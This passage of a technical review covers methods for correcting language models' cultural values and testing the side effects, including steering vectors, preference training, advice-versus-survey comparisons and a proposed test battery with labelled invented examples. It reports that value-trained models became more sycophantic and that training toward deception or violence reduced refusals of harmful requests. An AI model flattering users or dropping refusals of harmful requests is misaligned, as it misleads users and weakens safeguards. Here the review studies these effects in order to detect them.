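Steering can also be used to try to make a model give the same facts in different languages. In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, Manev (2026) tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. The questions, such as what citizenship someone who has held two passports has, often have several defensible answers. This approach matches English to one other language at a time, whereas CLAS is designed to bring all languages together.

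Manev compared three main methods:

- A prompt in English told the model to take the perspective of a typical person born, raised and living in the country.
- A steering vector came from pairs of answers, one that the model preferred in English and one that it preferred in the other language.
- Direct preference optimization trained a small adapter on the same pairs.

The next table gives the Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's English answers and its answers in the other language, where 0 means identical distributions. It covers the version of the test with the most reliable improvements.

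| Language | No correction | Prompt | Vector | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 0.583 | 0.490 | 0.504 | 0.501 |
| German | 0.524 | 0.396 | 0.436 | 0.458 |
| Spanish | 0.466 | 0.411 | 0.436 | 0.462 |

The prompt did best in all three languages, but each language had only about 25 test subjects, so the differences between methods could be noise. None of the Spanish improvements was statistically significant.

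The methods differed more clearly in their side effects. On ordinary facts that needed no correction, the vectors changed the distance to the other language's answers by an average of 0.018, compared with 0.003 for the prompt and 0.002 for preference training. In one setting, the Spanish vector made results worse on 234 subjects and better on 58. The vectors also took much more work, because Manev had to search 48 layers and 15 strengths for each language and version of the test. The best strengths ranged from 2 to 30.

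Manev then tested whether the corrections carried over to everyday customs, with 50 English questions for each country. One question, for example, was whether "you" sit down to dinner at about 7 pm or about 10 pm. Without correction, the model chose the local option 33% of the time. The prompt raised this to 86%, while the vector and the preference training left it at 33%.

This test favours the prompt, which names the country and tells the model to answer as someone who lives there. The vectors and adapters were trained only on facts such as people's occupations and citizenship, so there was little reason to expect them to change answers about dinner times. Gemini 3.1 Pro also drafted the questions, with instructions that allowed stereotypes, so a model playing a stereotypical Spaniard would do well. Even so, the result suggests that Gemma already had the relevant knowledge and only needed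 to be told which country's perspective to take. A vector meant to change answers about family duty or religion should probably be built from examples on those subjects, and it should have to outperform a one-sentence prompt on questions that weren't used to build it.

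## Testing the corrected model outside the survey

A correction that improves survey fit helps users only if it also changes the advice they get, and it may make the model worse at other tasks. A developer has to test for both effects before releasing the corrected model.

### Survey questions rewritten as requests for advice

*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 the same 55 WVS items in two forms. The items came from the questions on which countries disagree most and covered topics such as gender, religion and political authority. In the survey form, Claude saw each original question and its scale five times and had to reply with only an option. In the advice form, a user described a dilemma involving the same value. For example, the item on whether homosexuality is justifiable became the dilemma of a parent whose 19-year-old son has just come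 out and whose family disagrees about how to respond.

Claude answered each dilemma once with no country mentioned and once for each of 12 countries, after a sentence such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt". A separate instance of Claude then rated all 715 pieces of advice on the original survey scales. A human coder rated 40 of them and agreed closely with Claude's ratings (a weighted kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement).

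In the survey form, Claude's position fell outside the range of the 90 country averages on 31 of the 47 items with enough valid answers. This is not very surprising, because any single respondent who picks the end of a scale will usually fall outside a range of averages.

In the advice form, naming a country made little difference. Of the 545 item-country pairs with survey data, the position changed in only 138, moving towards the country's average in 83 and away from it in 55. Only 3.5% of replies deferred to the user's own culture or values. A developer therefore can't assume that advice will follow the user's stated country just because survey answers do.

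Pourdavood describes the values as consistent across the two forms, but reports no figure for their agreement. The study's correlation of 0.98 compares survey answers with and without a system prompt. Any figure for agreement between the two forms would also need a correction for the coding, because the coder never rated advice above 9 on a ten-point scale, while Claude's survey answer was 10 on several items. On those items, the two forms would differ by at least a point even if the advice expressed the same values. A developer can check for this by having the coder rate texts written to represent each end of the scale.

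The study has other limits. Each dilemma had one wording, and a single model both answered the advice questions and coded the answers. Pourdavood also didn't vary the prompt language, so the results don't measure drift. Translating the dilemmas would be a straightforward way to measure it.

### How well a questionnaire predicts decisions

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, do report how well the two kinds of test agree. They took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and wrote possible actions for each, with each action expressing a different one of Schwartz's ten values. Ten models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, chose among four actions at a time and also completed Schwartz's questionnaire. The correlation between a model's ten questionnaire scores and its ten scenario scores averaged 0.32, compared with 0.41 for 47 American participants.

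The scenarios may explain part of the mismatch. Every pair of models made almost identical choices overall, with correlations of at least 0.99, and the models' average matched the human average just as closely. Perhaps some values lead to better advice on Reddit problems, whoever is choosing. For example, an action that expresses a desire for power is seldom the best response to a family quarrel. If so, these scenarios can't show much about how models differ, and a test of drift needs dilemmas with several defensible answers. The scenarios were less sensitive to wording than the questionnaire, with scores varying across five wordings by 2.5% of their mean, compared with 9.3% for the questionnaire.

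People's questionnaire answers are also a poor guide to their judgments in particular situations. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited over 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore for *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* They completed value questionnaires, then ranked the values that mattered to them in realistic situations. A person's questionnaire answers correctly predicted which of two values they would rank higher in a situation about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this shortfall may be due to measurement error, because a language model converted the rankings into Schwartz's categories.

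Participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction on law and rights (0.201 against 0.153), but much less on personal life choices (0.115 against 0.361). A model could therefore match a population's survey answers perfectly and still give advice that most of that population would reject. Testing the advice requires people's judgments of the same situations.

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) found substantial gaps between stated values and chosen actions in six models, and the gaps varied by value, culture and topic. Researchers also disagree about how removing a test's answer options affects the results. According to Didenko and colleagues, Kabir and colleagues found that cultural effects became stronger, while Moore and colleagues found relatively consistent answers across formats.

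### Whether a trained change carries over

The studies above compare two measurements of an unchanged model. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (Nie, Mai and colleagues, 2025) instead changes a model's survey answers and then looks for effects outside the survey. The researchers fine-tuned three models to rate statements from 1 to 6. The training answer was always 1 for one target value and the model's own usual rating for the other nine. A control model was trained the same way, but on its usual ratings for all ten values.

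On new statements about the target value, ratings fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average. Ratings for the other values moved by 0.2 to 0.6. The researchers then gave the models Reddit posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, the writer has refused to lend money to a struggling friend, to protect their own finances. A model trained to care less about security should be more likely to blame the writer. The score adds up the changes in probability:

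gain = change for the expected verdict − change for the opposite verdict + ½ × change for the neutral verdict

| Model | Survey fine-tuning | DPO | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 5.1% | 1.1% | −0.8% to 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% | −3.6% | 0.7% to 1.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.5% | 0.3% | −0.4% to 1.2% |

In this formula, each percentage point of probability moved from the opposite verdict to the expected one counts twice, so Llama's 10.6% is equivalent to moving about 5 points. That is a small change for a model whose survey ratings had fallen by nearly half the length of the scale. DPO and steering had even weaker results, but both used contrasting survey statements, and pairs of replies to real dilemmas might have worked better.

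Training against conformity lowered the survey ratings of all three models as intended, but their verdicts moved slightly the wrong way. Nie and colleagues noticed that most of the conformity statements were about following rules and showing restraint. When they rewrote the statements to describe actions, the gain became positive for every model, at 2.0% to 3.6%. The wording of the training data can evidently affect whether a correction changes behaviour. The models chose from fixed verdicts in these tests, so the results don't show what happens to open-ended advice.

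### Comparing open-ended answers across languages

The values a model expresses in open-ended answers can change with the language of the prompt. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compares the replies of 21 models with human preferences. The replies mostly expressed secular and self-expression values in every language, except that some models switched to traditional and survival values in Hindi. A correction that removed the difference between languages on multiple-choice questions might not remove it in open-ended answers.

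Human raters can judge such replies, but they may prefer text originally written in their own language because it reads more naturally. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), which tests the morals that models draw from stories in 14 languages, the researchers translated every moral into another language before translating it into the rater's, so that none kept the advantage of native phrasing. A developer could do the same with advice. Repeated translation also flattens tone, so this method is better for comparing positions than for comparing warmth or politeness.

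### What else changes when a developer trains in a value

Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, studied the side effects of training a model to express one value. They tested 15 values, from empathy and honesty to deception and violence, on eight versions of three models with 8 to 13 billion parameters. They used a language model to list the values expressed in the responses of four existing preference datasets. For each target value, they kept the pairs in which only one response expressed it and trained the model with DPO to favour that response. They also tried a system prompt that named the value. The table shows how often replies to 6,360 writing requests on political issues expressed the target value.

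| Model | Unchanged | Prompt | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, before post-training | 1.4% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1, post-trained | 2.8% | 16.2% | 4.3% | 21.5% |
| OLMo 2, post-trained | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |
| Mistral Nemo, post-trained | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |

For the post-trained models, the prompt produced nearly all of the correction. The results on related values, safety and flattery come from models that had both post-training and the prompt, so the prompt may have caused most of those side effects too.

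Models trained for one value also expressed related values, such as innovation in models trained for creativity and fairness in those trained for justice. Sometimes models expressed opposed values instead of the target. Post-trained models that the researchers had pushed towards deception most often expressed transparency and accountability, which Arora and colleagues attribute to earlier safety training. Values with more training data didn't always appear more often. Justice had 3,590 training pairs and appeared in 50% of replies, while curiosity had 15,758 and appeared in 14%.

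On 500 harmful requests, models refused more often after training for empathy, honesty, legality or privacy, and less often after training for violence or deception. Training for creativity lowered refusals even more than training for violence or deception, which a developer would be unlikely to guess. Because every request was harmful, a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score, so the extra refusals could mean better judgment or just more caution.

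All 15 values made the models use more empathetic language and more validation of the user's feelings and opinions. Arora and colleagues conclude that the models became more sycophantic. This is plausible, but their test measured only the language, and comforting a user is different from agreeing with a false claim. A direct test would have the user state a wrong answer and count how often the model agrees.

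Arora and colleagues report small effects on question answering. Average changes were at most 0.01 on MMLU and 0.05 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, they ranged from −5.6 to +4.2. The units are unclear, but if the GSM8K figures are fractions of 1, as testing software usually reports them, they range from a loss of 3 percentage points to a gain of 5. The researchers also used the software's default settings, which normally add no system prompt. If there was no system prompt, they tested post-trained models whose expressed values had barely changed.

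The whole study was in English, but flattery, at least, seems to depend on language. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that the prompt language affected how often three models agreed with a user's stance. The association was strongest for Claude, with a Cramér's V of about 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### A test battery

A reasonable set of tests compares the model before and after the correction on all of the following:

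| Test | What to run | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and reasoning | The same questions in every supported language | A loss in any one language |
| Refusals | Harmful requests, and harmless ones on sensitive topics | Fewer refusals of the first kind or more of the second |
| Flattery | Questions where the user states a wrong answer | More agreement with the user |
| Fluency and variety | Several long replies to each request, rated by native speakers | Clumsy phrasing, or replies that become more alike |
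| Individual countries | Survey fit for each country separately | Countries that got worse |
| Held-out questions | New topics, and preferably a different survey | The improvement disappears |
| Groups within a country | Answers by class, sex and age | Gaps between groups that differ greatly from the survey's |

Asking the same questions before and after the correction makes the comparison more precise. If, out of n questions, the correction turns b right answers into wrong ones and c wrong answers into right ones, accuracy changes by (c − b)/n, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/n. With n = 1,000, b = 60 and c = 40, accuracy falls by 2 points with a standard error of 1 point, which is just enough to count as evidence. With 250 questions and the same proportions, the standard error is 2 points and the loss could easily be due to chance. A developer who tests 20 languages at the 5% significance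 level should expect about one false alarm, and can use new questions to retest any language that shows a loss.

Each language needs its own baseline, because answer quality differs between languages even before the model is corrected. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that open-ended answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. A language model graded the answers, so the researchers checked its grading by translating some answers. English answers translated into Hindi still scored better than Hindi answers translated into English, which suggests that the difference was in the answers, not the grader.

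The same applies to refusals and other unusable answers. On the Political Compass, Gurgurov and colleagues found that 0.3% to 1.8% of English answers were unusable, depending on the model, while every model had a high rate in Persian. Counting refusals also misses replies that partly comply. *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities* (Basu, Kolari and Yu, 2025) instead graded replies on a five-point scale, in languages with large and small amounts of training data. GPT-5 averaged 4.73 on preventing harm, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1.98.

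A developer can measure variety by counting how many different values appear across a set of replies. In Arora and colleagues' study, naming a value in the prompt reduced this number for every model, while training alone left it about the same or raised it.

Even if a correction had no effect, about half of the countries would appear slightly worse by chance. A count of the countries that got worse should therefore include only those whose fit fell by more than it varies between repeated runs of the same model.

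### Testing for stereotypes within a country

A model can match a country's average answer while misrepresenting nearly everyone in it. The following invented figures are for one question, answered on a ten-point scale, in a country with equal numbers of younger and older adults.

| Source | Under 45 | 45 and over | Average | Gap ÷ survey gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 7.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 1 |
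| Model that ignores age | 5.6 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 0.07 |
| Model that exaggerates age | 9.0 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 2.33 |

Both models fit the country's average perfectly. The last column shows that the first gives everyone nearly the same answer, while the second greatly exaggerates a real difference between generations. To run this test, the developer has to state the person's age in the prompt. The survey also needs enough respondents in each group. AlKhamissi and colleagues' Egyptian sample had only seven people with a lower education, which is too few.

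Values can differ nearly as much within a country as between countries. Using Schwartz's values, Yao and colleagues measured an average difference of 0.306 between demographic groups in the same culture and 0.354 between cultures. When language models simulated these groups, their answers varied less than the real ones and generally fitted people aged 18 to 44 better than those aged 45 and over. The simulated answers were also closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what they personally valued, which is consistent with the models having learned a country's reputation.

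### An invented example of the decision

Suppose a developer serves six countries and is deciding whether to release a correction (all figures here are imaginary). The error is the distance between the model's answers and a country's survey average on held-out questions that name the country and are answered on a ten-point scale.

| Country | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1.6 |
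| B | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| C | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| D | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| E | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| F | 1.6 | 2.3 |

The average error falls from 2.2 to 1.7, but the fit gets worse for E and F, two of the six countries. People in F speak a language that has little training text and isn't used in the other five countries. The model's accuracy on a reasoning test falls from 55% to 47% in that language and doesn't change in the others. When the prompt names the same country, the average gap between languages shrinks from 1.8 points to 0.7.

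A developer who can switch the correction off for users in E and F has three options. The table assumes that the gap between languages is the same for every country.

| Result | No correction | Correction everywhere | Off for E and F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 2.20 | 1.70 | 1.47 |
| Countries that got worse | – | 2 | 0 |
| Average gap between languages | 1.80 | 0.70 | 1.07 |
| Reasoning accuracy in F's language | 55% | 47% | 55% |

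A developer who wants the model to fit the survey should switch the correction off for E and F, because that gives the lowest error and leaves no country worse off. If the correction can't be switched off for those two, whether to release the corrected model depends on how the developer weighs the countries. Counting them equally favours releasing it. But if half of all users live in E and a tenth in each of the others, the average error per user only falls from 1.64 to 1.62, which hardly justifies the damage to the fit in F. A developer who refuses to make any country worse off would reject the correction.

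For a developer who wants consistency, applying the correction everywhere gives the smallest gap between languages. But it lowers reasoning accuracy by 8 points for people in F, who would get worse help with homework and contracts. If the developer had set a limit of, say, 2 points on any loss in task quality, this option would fail, and the best remaining option would be to switch the correction off for E and F. The developer has to set the limit before seeing the results, since it is easy to decide afterwards that an 8-point loss in a small market is acceptable. Because the developer picked E and F by looking at these questions, the 1.47 also needs to be confirmed on new ones.
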